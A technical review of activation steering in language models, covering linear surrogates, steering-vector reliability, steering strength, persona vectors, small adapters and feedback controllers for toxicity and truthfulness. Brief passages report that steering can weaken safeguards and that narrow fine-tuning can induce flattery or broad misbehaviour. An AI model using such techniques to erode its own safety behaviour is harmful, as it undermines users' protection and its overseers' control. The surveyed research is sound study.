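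In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) used a linear map to reproduce the output of several models for a given input, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. At high numerical precision, the relative error was about one part in a million. The method freezes the nonlinear parts of the computation at their values for that input. For example, freezing one factor of $x^2$ at 3 gives the linear function $3x$, which is exactly right at $x = 3$. At $x = 3.1$, it gives 9.3, while the true value is 9.61 and the ordinary linear approximation gives 9.6. Golden states that the map holds only at its own input, not at nearby ones, so it can help explain an output but can't predict the effect of steering.

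### Far from the operating point

A layer's Jacobian is exact only for infinitely small changes. For larger ones, Skifstad and colleagues assume that the error at distance $d$ from the operating point is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Ld^2$, where $L$ measures how sharply the layer curves. An error that is 1% of the change at a distance of 1 could be 10% at a distance of 10 and 100% at a distance of 100. They estimate $L$ from the largest value in a sample of runs, so an unusual prompt could have a higher value. On adversarial prompts and prompts in an unexpected language, their error bound became looser, but the controller's actual errors remained stable.

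Other experiments suggest that the response can change abruptly. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports tests on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers rotated the last token's activation at an early layer toward a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. The response stayed nearly flat for small rotations, then rose beyond a certain angle. The researchers interpret the flat region as a form of error correction, in which the later layers suppress small disturbances.

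The plateau ended at a smaller angle for directions representing single concepts, such as wealth or gender, than for mixtures of two concepts. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted curve implies that an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 6% further than either one alone to reach the end of the plateau. The difference is small, but a model that is linear or quadratic in the size of the push can't reproduce it.

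The plateaus are consistent with the near-perfect correlations in GPT-2-large, because a surrogate can predict small responses inside a plateau correctly and still miss what happens at its edge. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when one prompt's activation was gradually changed into another's, the output barely changed within a region and changed sharply at its boundary. The boundaries became sharper as models grew. A larger model could therefore be easier to describe near an operating point and still depart from that description more suddenly.

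At the strengths people use for steering, increasing the strength further may weaken the target trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports tests with steering coefficients from 1 to 20, in which the trait typically became stronger at first, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then weakened. A linear surrogate fitted to small coefficients would predict that the trait keeps getting stronger.

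Generating text adds another source of error, because each chosen token becomes part of the next input. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied how small disturbances travel through the layers and from token to token. The attention and feed-forward steps amplified disturbances, while rescaling and adding each correction to the incoming vector counteracted the growth. But when the model generated text from slightly different starting activations, the internal trajectories stayed close for a while and then jumped apart. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can make the model pick a different one, and it then continues a different text. A smaller model can therefore be accurate within each forward pass and still be inaccurate over a long answer.

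### Are features directions?

Both the surrogate and the controller of Skifstad and colleagues represent a concept by one direction per layer. They depend on the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides this hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a single line in activation space and that an activation is a sum of a few of these features, each multiplied by its strength.

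There is good evidence for the weaker claim that directions approximate some features. Researchers have found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and moving activations along them reliably changes the corresponding behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the approximation is good for some features over a useful range, but that the strong claim about all features is "almost certainly false".

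Days of the week are a counterexample. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle, just as the week repeats after Sunday. By changing activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also showed that these models use such circles to solve problems like finding the day two days after Monday.

No fixed steering vector can move every day of the week forward by one. On an idealised circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. If Monday is at $(1, 0)$, the vector that takes it to Tuesday is $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding the same vector to Thursday moves it off the circle and about 18 degrees back toward Wednesday. A rotation would work for every day. Rotation is a linear operation, so a small linear surrogate that included both dimensions of the circle could represent it, though a single direction could not. Engels and colleagues accept that their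 circles are linear in this wider sense.

A model may also contain a feature in a form that a linear readout can't use. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing features linearly from accessing them linearly, and proves that nonlinear decoding can achieve more. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a small nonlinear probe could identify a concept involving sequences with over 90% accuracy by layer 5, but a linear readout aligned with the model's output could not detect it until layer 18. That readout was not fitted to the earlier layers, so a linear probe trained on them might have done better.

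A direction that works well in one context can also reverse in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. The first direction they found scored false answers as factual when the conversation began with an announcement that it was "opposite day", followed by some examples. They then added opposite-day examples to the training data to obtain a direction that didn't depend on which answer the model was expected to give.

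They tested this sturdier direction on conversations in which the assistant claims to be conscious, or praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The direction still worked for basic science questions, but it reversed for questions on the conversation's topic, scoring factual answers as less factual than false ones. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have taken part.

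Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they don't know what causes the change. In further tests, steering along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A surrogate built at the start of such a conversation could have the wrong sign by the end. The directions were also least stable in the largest model, a trend that counts against the optimistic reading of the GPT-2 results.

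### Which outputs can be reached at all?

An engineer can also treat a model as a black box and study which outputs a user can obtain, as Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) do in *GenCtrl*. An output is reachable from a starting context if some sequence of allowed inputs produces it. It is controllable if it is reachable from a large share of starting contexts, such as 90%, a relaxed standard that Amo Alonso and Pavone also use.

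They estimate the reachable set by sampling. Suppose the output is a formality score between 0 and 1, divided into $N$ bins. If random inputs land in a certain bin with probability at least $p$, the chance that $m$ samples all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the number of samples has to satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

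With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ set to 0.05, 104 samples are enough, though the theorem also requires at least $N$ samples. The calculation doesn't require a Jacobian, small deviations or knowledge of the model. For controllability, Cheng and colleagues repeat the sampling from many contexts and keep only the outputs they reached from every context.

In the main experiment, three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters were asked to write stories with a given level of formality, and received a formality score after each attempt. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The models often overcorrected, writing too formally after feedback that they had been too informal, or the reverse.

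A model that can reach every score may still miss the one the user asked for. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the range of controllable outputs grew with size, but accuracy improved little beyond about 4 billion. Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random.

Cheng and colleagues mostly steered with prompts, although their method also applies to steering vectors. A differently worded prompt may still produce an output that they found uncontrollable, because the result depends on the inputs they sampled. The guarantee holds only for the chosen inputs, starting contexts and scoring method, so an engineer who changes any of these has to sample again.

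## How reliably do steering vectors and small adapters change behaviour?

A steering vector usually shifts a model's average behaviour in the intended direction, but its effect on a single prompt is much less certain. For some behaviours, it shifts the model the wrong way on nearly half of prompts. Trained vectors and small adapters have stronger effects. But in an October 2026 comparison of 23 methods, no activation-editing method achieved more than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage elsewhere.

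### Building a steering vector

The standard recipe, called difference of means, has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ only in the target behaviour. For honesty, one pair might be the question "Is the sky often blue?" followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation at one token, such as the answer, in each layer.
3. At each layer, subtract the negative texts' average activation from the positive texts' average to get the steering vector $v$.
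4. Test the vectors on separate prompts and keep the layer that works best.
5. Choose a strength $\alpha$. When the model runs, add $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$ at that layer.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and three positive texts give $(3,2)$, $(4,1)$ and $(2,3)$. Their average is $(3,2)$. If the matching negative texts give $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0,4)$, their average is $(1,2)$, and subtracting it from the positive average gives $v = (2,0)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, adding $\alpha v$ changes a new activation from $(1,3)$ to $(2,3)$.

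The effect on the answer depends on the later layers. Before choosing a token, the model gives each possible token a raw score, or logit. The honest answer's lead is its logit minus the dishonest answer's logit. Suppose the later layers compute this lead as $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ on one prompt and as $-0.3x_1 + x_2$ on another. The same steering vector then raises the lead by 1 on the first prompt and lowers it by 0.3 on the second.

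### Effects on individual prompts

Early work mostly reported averages, which hide such reversals. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the lead separately for each question in 40 sets of two-option questions. They used Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results for each question. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half were negative.

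Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. One behaviour was easier to steer when the desired answer was option A, another when it was option B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they built the vectors. When they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the vectors still tended to work where they had worked before, but their effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer models towards behaviour they don't normally show.

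In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for ways to predict these failures. They built a vector for each of 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B, using 250 training samples, and tested it on 500 test samples. On about a third of the test samples, the vector shifted the model away from the intended behaviour. This share ranged from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst, and 50% is the share that a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer.

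Two measurements predicted how well a vector would work. The first is how closely the difference within each training pair matches the direction of the final vector. In the example above, the three differences are $(2,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,-1)$, which all point roughly the same way. Differences of $(5,1)$, $(3,-4)$ and $(-2,3)$ would also average to $(2,0)$, but the last one points partly backwards. The second is how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the vector, relative to their spread. When the two groups overlap heavily, steering has a smaller effect and more often has the opposite of the intended effect.

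More training data doesn't make steering reliable. Braun and colleagues got very different vectors from one draw to the next with 5 to 30 samples, but nearly identical vectors with 200 or more. A few hundred samples are therefore enough to make a vector reproducible, even for a behaviour on which it fails half the time. Changing the style of the training prompts didn't help much either. Different styles often gave vectors pointing in quite different directions, but *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that the same behaviours stayed unreliable.

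Other apparent failures come from how researchers extract the vector. Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues created a benchmark of 512 concepts, including fears, moods and expert personas. They train a predictor to recognise a concept from activations recorded at one of the few formatting tokens that end every prompt, then use the direction to which the predictor responds most strongly as the steering vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports that this method, with the original choice of token, successfully steered Llama-3.1-8B on 49% of the concepts. Recording activations at a different formatting token raised success on fears from about 10% to 75%, but lowered success on moods from 99% to 73%.

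Davarmanesh and colleagues solved this by choosing the token separately at each layer. Their positive prompts begin with an instruction that evokes the concept, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage, and they choose the token that attends most strongly to that instruction. This raised overall success to 78%. They also trained the predictor to estimate how strongly a token attends to the instruction, instead of only whether the instruction is present, and steered only layers where that attention was significant. Together the changes raised success to about 95%. These are percentages of concepts, so they don't measure how often steering fails on individual prompts. The improvement does show that a failed vector is weak evidence that a model can't be steered.

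A third kind of failure depends on the prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that the most common failures, 30–90% depending on the model family, occurred when the prompt's activation pointed away from the concept direction. In another 10–27% of failures, the model was highly sensitive to small changes, and steering had almost no effect.

### Choosing the strength

Steering has no effect when it is too weak and ruins the text when it is too strong. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why using a simplified language model, which stores one vector per context and turns it into token probabilities with a single matrix. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, steering with strength $\alpha$ multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to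 1. $M(z)$ is the token's average log probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones.

Suppose the target is joy and there are three possible next tokens, "ecstatic" with $M = 4$, "happy" with $M = 2$ and "table" with $M = 0$:

| Strength | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 2 | 84% | 14% | 3% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

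The combined probability of the two joyful tokens increases with steering strength. But "happy" peaks and then declines, and at a strength of 3 the model writes "ecstatic" almost every time. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall in this way, and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those within it. So there is a useful range of strengths in which the concept is common and the wording still varies.

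They also calculate the cost in cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For small strengths the increase is approximately

$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \,\text{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$, and $\text{Var}_j(M)$ is how much $M$ varies among the tokens that follow it. Doubling a small strength quadruples the cost. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This follows almost directly from their assumption of perfect training, since any change to perfect predictions makes them worse. It doesn't follow that steering lowers the score on every particular task.

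Experiments on 11 language models largely agreed with the theory. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off because a transformer rescales its activations. Once $\alpha v$ is much larger than the rest of the activation, the rescaled result is nearly the same for every prompt, so the output barely depends on what the user wrote. At a strength of 200, steering toward evil put words such as "murderous" and "deadly" among the most likely next tokens. In some cases punctuation became most likely instead, and the text degenerated, which may help explain earlier findings that a trait weakens again at high strengths.

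In the theory, the best steering strength also differs between contexts, so any fixed strength is a compromise. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the model's internal response to steering to forecast whether steering will succeed or fail in one of two ways. These forecasts can guide the choice of settings.

### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A designer who wants a model to mention bridges could simply ask it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with up to 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5,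 and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

| Method | What it does | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a tailored instruction to the input | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a module that edits activations along a few directions | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | Trains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains low-rank adapters | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering direction | 0.543 |
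| Difference of means | Subtracts average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a direction from a separate network that splits activations into features | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Uses a probe's weights as the steering vector | 0.098 |

LoReFT and ReFT-r1 are forms of representation fine-tuning, which trains a small module to edit a model's activations without changing its weights. During training, ReFT-r1 scores each token by taking the dot product of its activation with a direction $w$ and setting negative results to zero. It then multiplies $w$ by the average of the $k$ highest scores and adds the result to every token's activation. For example, if the scores are 3, 1 and 0 and $k = 2$, it adds $2w$. Training adjusts $w$ to make the model more likely to produce the example answers.

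Once trained, $w$ works as an ordinary steering vector with a chosen strength. It has as many numbers as a difference-of-means vector but scored more than twice as high, so the gap comes from how Wu and colleagues found the direction. Given one passage with the concept and one without, the probe scored the one with the concept higher about 94% of the time, nearly the best result of any method, but its weights were almost useless for steering. The direction that best separates activations isn't necessarily one that the later layers respond to.

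The ranking depends partly on how carefully researchers apply each method. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark by selecting and labelling features better. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a method called A-PSR to imitate how a prompt changes activations, varying the steering strength from token to token. A-PSR beat prompting on the parts of the benchmark they tested.

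Steering also depends on how specific the target is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets at three levels. A personality target, for example, might be to express autonomy at the broadest level, to express it through self-directed choices at the next, and to use the word "self-authored" at the narrowest. On Gemma-2-9B's personality targets, prompting scored about 3.0, 3.2 and 3.2 out of 4, from broadest to narrowest. Difference of means scored 3.1 at both of the broader levels but only 0.05 at the narrowest, no better than the unsteered model, while a trained vector scored 2.1 at that level. Difference of means averages over many texts, which seems to capture a general tendency well but a particular word hardly at all.

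### What else changes

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the October comparison of 23 methods, measured the target concept as well as fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and responses to harmful requests. It averaged eleven of the side-effect measures with equal weight and plotted the average against how strongly the answers expressed the concept. On both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. On the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept grade by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average side effect of 0.12 on the combined scale.

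They also built vectors from English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are results for the 2B model, with every grade on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost: English / other languages | Fluency lost: English / other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
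| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

For difference of means, the concept gain was almost the same in the other languages, but the losses more than doubled. A designer who measured only the concept gain would conclude that the vector worked equally well in every language.

Weighting the measures differently could change the ranking, since some methods beat prompting on individual measures. Steering also has an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks, so a designer can increase it until the concept is as prominent as they want. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, these gains disappeared or became losses, which suggests that the target concept shares directions with other abilities. Both Gemma models date from 2024,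 so the ranking could differ on today's strongest models.

Stronger steering can reduce a model's performance. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stickland and colleagues in which strong steering sometimes reduced performance about as much as halving the computation used to train the model. *SteeringSafety* (2025), which covers nine areas including refusal, hallucination and bias, reports that steering one safety behaviour routinely shifts others. Because small changes can easily influence a large model, they can also weaken its safeguards.

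### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the difference-of-means recipe to character traits such as flattery and called the results persona vectors. Their method takes a plain-language description of a trait, automatically generates prompts that encourage or suppress it, computes the difference in average activations between the two sets of prompts, and keeps the layer where steering has the strongest effect (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

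Persona vectors are useful partly because fine-tuning can accidentally change a model's character. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews evidence that such training moves activations along existing persona vectors, because this fits the data more easily than learning the narrow behaviour alone. Adding such a vector produces the bad behaviour, and subtracting it suppresses it.

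A designer can therefore subtract the unwanted trait's vector every time the finished model runs. Alternatively, the designer can add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterward. Suppose that fitting the data would normally move activations three units toward flattery. If the added vector already supplies those three units, changing the weights in that direction does little to improve the fit, and the model can still learn the rest of the data. Removing the vector then removes the flattery too.

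In Chen and colleagues' tests, subtracting the vector more strongly at inference lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering during training preserved those scores better. One likely reason is that subtracting the vector at inference disturbs activations whenever anyone uses the model, while a model steered during training runs without the vector afterward. But steering during training only helps if the designer has identified the unwanted trait before training ends.

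### Larger models

Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues are the most optimistic about scale. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025; published in *Science* in February 2026) reports that newer, larger models are more steerable. The directions used for steering also helped to detect hallucinations and toxic content. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. Steering improved translation from Python to C++, so it can improve skills that seem unrelated. The researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

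*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports the opposite trend. It fits the effect of a steering vector with the curve

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4e^{-0.42x}$$

If $x$ is the number of parameters in billions, the effect falls from 0.21 at 7 billion to 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit almost any three points, so the fit is little evidence for the formula, though the decline could still be real. The paper suggests that the extra computation in a larger model outweighs the effect of a vector added at one layer.

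These two findings can both be true because the Llama 2 experiment measured how much a given amount of steering changes the model's behaviour, while Belkin's group counted the concepts that steering can produce at all. A larger model could need stronger steering and still respond to more concepts.

Most other evidence suggests that steering continues to work at larger sizes without steadily improving:

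- *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a clear effect in five models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, but no detectable trend among Qwen3 models up to 14 billion.
- In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering could fully switch the output between English and Chinese in four larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The best layers differed from model to model, so a setting that works on one may fail on another.
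- *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering could change which software tool a model called. In one test it succeeded 81–100% of the time in instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, and 27–92% in smaller ones. Above that threshold, larger models weren't always better.

Alternatives to steering also improve with model size. In *AxBench*, prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B one, while difference of means stayed at 0.24. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) found that combining prompts with mild steering worked better as Llama models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and attributed much of the improvement to better instruction following. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) tested small trained inputs, called steering tokens, on making a model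 show three behaviours at once. Their accuracy rose from 59.5% at 8 billion parameters to 68.0% at 14 billion, while that of written instructions rose slightly more, from 52.1% to 61.4%.

### Supplying a skill or selecting one

Adapters can be much smaller than the earlier rank-8 example. A rank-one adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + ba^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are trained vectors. For an input $h$, it adds $b$ scaled by the number $a^\top h$, so it measures the input along one direction and shifts the output along another. In a model of width 4,096, this takes 8,192 trained numbers per square matrix.

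*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained far fewer parameters. Its method, TinyLoRA, can shrink an adapter to a single parameter. With 13 trained parameters, a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. On harder tests, including competition mathematics, TinyLoRA recovered 90% of the usual improvement from training with a thousandth as many trained parameters.

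The adapter's 13 numbers probably select or strengthen a way of reasoning that the model acquired in its original training. At 16 bits each, they take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 characters of plain English text. That is enough space for the instruction "think step by step", which takes 18 characters, but it seems too little for a method of solving maths problems.

The training method affected how small the adapter could be. Morris and colleagues got these results only with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce example answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. This may be because the adapter also has to copy the examples' wording and layout, whereas a reward mostly indicates whether an answer is correct.

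*Tina* (2025) describes a less extreme case, in which low-rank adapters, also trained by reinforcement learning, can turn a style of reasoning on or off in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But that model had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, so the adapters didn't have to create the skill from nothing.

Steering vectors seem to depend on existing skills in the same way. In the tool-calling experiments, the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, was no better than chance at matching requests to one of 15 tools, and steering had no useful effect on it.

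An adapter with millions of parameters has room to store new facts or procedures, and may both select old skills and add new ones. A 26-byte adapter can add very little. If the model misunderstands a kind of problem, the adapter's 13 parameters might make it reason for longer, but they have almost no room to store the correction it needs.

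## Does feedback make steering more reliable?

In most published comparisons, steering with feedback is more accurate on average than steering without it, and does less damage when the steering direction is poor. No feedback method yet guarantees anything about what a model writes. The proofs cover quantities inside the model, such as a probe's score, and several depend on constants that researchers can only estimate from samples.

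### Proportional, integral and derivative control

The standard industrial controller, known as PID, adds together three corrections. To apply it to activations, an engineer treats layers as time steps and measures the gap between a feature's target strength and its actual strength. The proportional correction scales with the gap at the current layer, the integral correction with the running total of earlier gaps, and the derivative correction with the change in the gap since the previous layer.

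Suppose a feature starts 4 units below its target and each layer pushes it down by 1 unit. A proportional correction of half the gap shrinks the gap to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and it settles at 2, where the correction of 1 only cancels the layer's push. Adding a tenth of the running total of earlier gaps to the correction shrinks the gap to 3, 2.1, 1.35, 0.77 and 0.34. The gap then overshoots to −0.26 before returning to zero, because the accumulated correction has grown larger than the push.

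The derivative term weakens the correction while the gap is closing, which often reduces the overshoot. But in this example, a derivative multiplier of 0.2 increases the overshoot to 0.38, because the weaker correction gives the running total more time to build up.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that common steering methods are proportional controllers. They treat the difference between two contrasting sets' average activations as the gap, so adding a multiple of that difference is a proportional correction. They prove that in a linear approximation of the layers, such a correction leaves a permanent gap if the layers keep disturbing the feature. Their method adds the other two terms:

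$$u_k = a\,r_k + b\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + c\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

Here $u_k$ is the correction at layer $k$, $r_k$ is the difference between the averages at that layer, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three multipliers. For toxicity, they calculated the corrections one layer at a time, applying the earlier corrections to the training prompts before measuring the next difference.

They tested the method on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model to write toxic text. Toxic outputs fell from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. The proportional version reduced them to 0.68% in Gemma and 1.21% in Llama. Gemma's results varied by about 0.2 percentage points between runs, so the method's small advantage over the proportional version in that model is uncertain.

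### Feedback during design or during use

In this formula, $r_k$ is an average over training prompts, so once the design is finished, $u_k$ is a fixed list of numbers that the method applies to every prompt. This supports the objection by Skifstad and colleagues that the method is in effect open loop, because it uses feedback only during design and does not adjust to each new prompt.

Averages can also hide errors. If one prompt is 3 units above the target and another is 3 below, the average gap is zero and the method detects neither error.

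The objection doesn't apply to directional ablation, one of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues classify as proportional. This method measures how far the current activation extends along the steering direction and subtracts that component. Its correction depends on the prompt, so it is feedback with a setpoint of zero.

When Skifstad and colleagues retested PID steering, 0.86% of Gemma-2-2B's outputs and 0.70% of Llama-3-8B's were toxic. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 3.52%, slightly higher than the 3.26% without steering. The researchers also built Setpoint-PID, a PID controller that measures the gap from its target on the current prompt as the model runs. With this controller, 0.60% of the same Qwen model's outputs were toxic. The two methods also define their targets differently, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

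### How A-LQR works

Skifstad and colleagues' main method, A-LQR, applies the linear-quadratic regulator to activations. The designer does most of the work in advance:

1. At each layer, compute the difference-of-means vector from toxic to benign prompts. Call its length $\mu_k$ and its direction $v_k$.
2. Set the target strength to $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$, where $\lambda$ is a single number that controls how strongly to steer.
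3. Compute each layer's Jacobian at the average benign activation, and choose penalties for missing the target and for making large corrections.
4. Work backward from the last layer to find a gain matrix $K_k$ for each layer, which takes into account how a correction will travel through the layers above.

When the model runs, the controller measures the feature's strength in the last token's activation $z_k$ and adds

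$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k$$

If the target is 5, the measured strength is 3 and $K_kv_k = (0.4, 0.1)$, the correction is $2 \times (0.4, 0.1) = (0.8, 0.2)$. At a measured strength of 4.5, the correction would be a quarter as large. At 6, its sign would reverse, because exceeding the target also counts as an error.

Because the vector $K_kv_k$ is the same for every prompt, A-LQR uses one steering vector per layer, and a linear probe sets its strength for each new token. The controller can't make corrections in any other direction, even if a prompt needs them. Reusing the gains also relies on Jacobians staying similar between prompts, which was only roughly true in the middle layers. The classical regulator's wide stability margins don't automatically carry over, because they assume a controller that acts continuously and responds to the whole state.

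On one graphics card, A-LQR slowed Llama-3-8B's generation from about 47 tokens per second to 34, while adding a fixed vector had almost no effect on speed.

### Results on toxicity and truthfulness

These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, with a separate MMLU score (the test of general knowledge) for each kind of steering:

| | Toxic outputs | MMLU, toxicity steering | Truthfulness score | MMLU, truthfulness steering |
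|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.72% | 82.5 | 55.3 | 82.8 |
| Setpoint-PID | 0.28% | 82.5 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| A-LQR | 0.22% | 82.8 | 84.7 | 75.4 |

For the 32B model, the toxicity figures correspond to 186 toxic outputs without steering, 14 with Setpoint-PID and 11 with A-LQR, over five runs of 1,000 prompts. Setpoint-PID, the simpler feedback controller, therefore achieved almost all of A-LQR's reduction. A-LQR had a clearer advantage in Llama-3-8B, where 0.12% of outputs were still toxic, compared with 0.66% under Setpoint-PID. In Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, A-LQR reduced toxic outputs from 5.64% to 1.12%, a fivefold reduction, compared with about seventeenfold in the 32B model.

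The truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by giving empty answers. A-LQR gained six points more than Setpoint-PID on this score but lost nearly four more on MMLU. Skifstad and colleagues built the steering directions from true and false answers in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, so some of the gain may reflect a good fit to that benchmark. The model didn't become more accurate in every area, since its MMLU score fell.

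The comparison also depends on the target, and A-LQR's more careful design seems to matter mainly when the target is extreme. On highly toxic prompts, unsteered Llama-3-8B produced toxic text 39.7% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, Setpoint-PID reduced this to 2.7%, while A-LQR reduced it only to 13.2%. With $\lambda = 2$, Setpoint-PID reached 0.3%, but the share of distinct words in its output fell from 26% to 4%. At the same setting, A-LQR produced toxic text 3.7% of the time and kept the share of distinct words at 17%.

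### What the error bound covers

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far steered activations can stray from a reference path, which consists of the average benign activation at each layer. If $\delta z_k$ is the deviation at layer $k$ and $d_k$ is its length, the lengths at successive layers satisfy

$$d_{k+1} \le g_k d_k + e_k + \tfrac{1}{2}L_k d_k^2$$

Here $g_k$ is the most that layer $k$ can stretch a deviation while the controller is acting. The term $e_k$ is needed because a layer that receives one average activation doesn't produce exactly the next one. As before, $L_k$ measures how sharply the layer curves. The full bound chains these steps across the layers.

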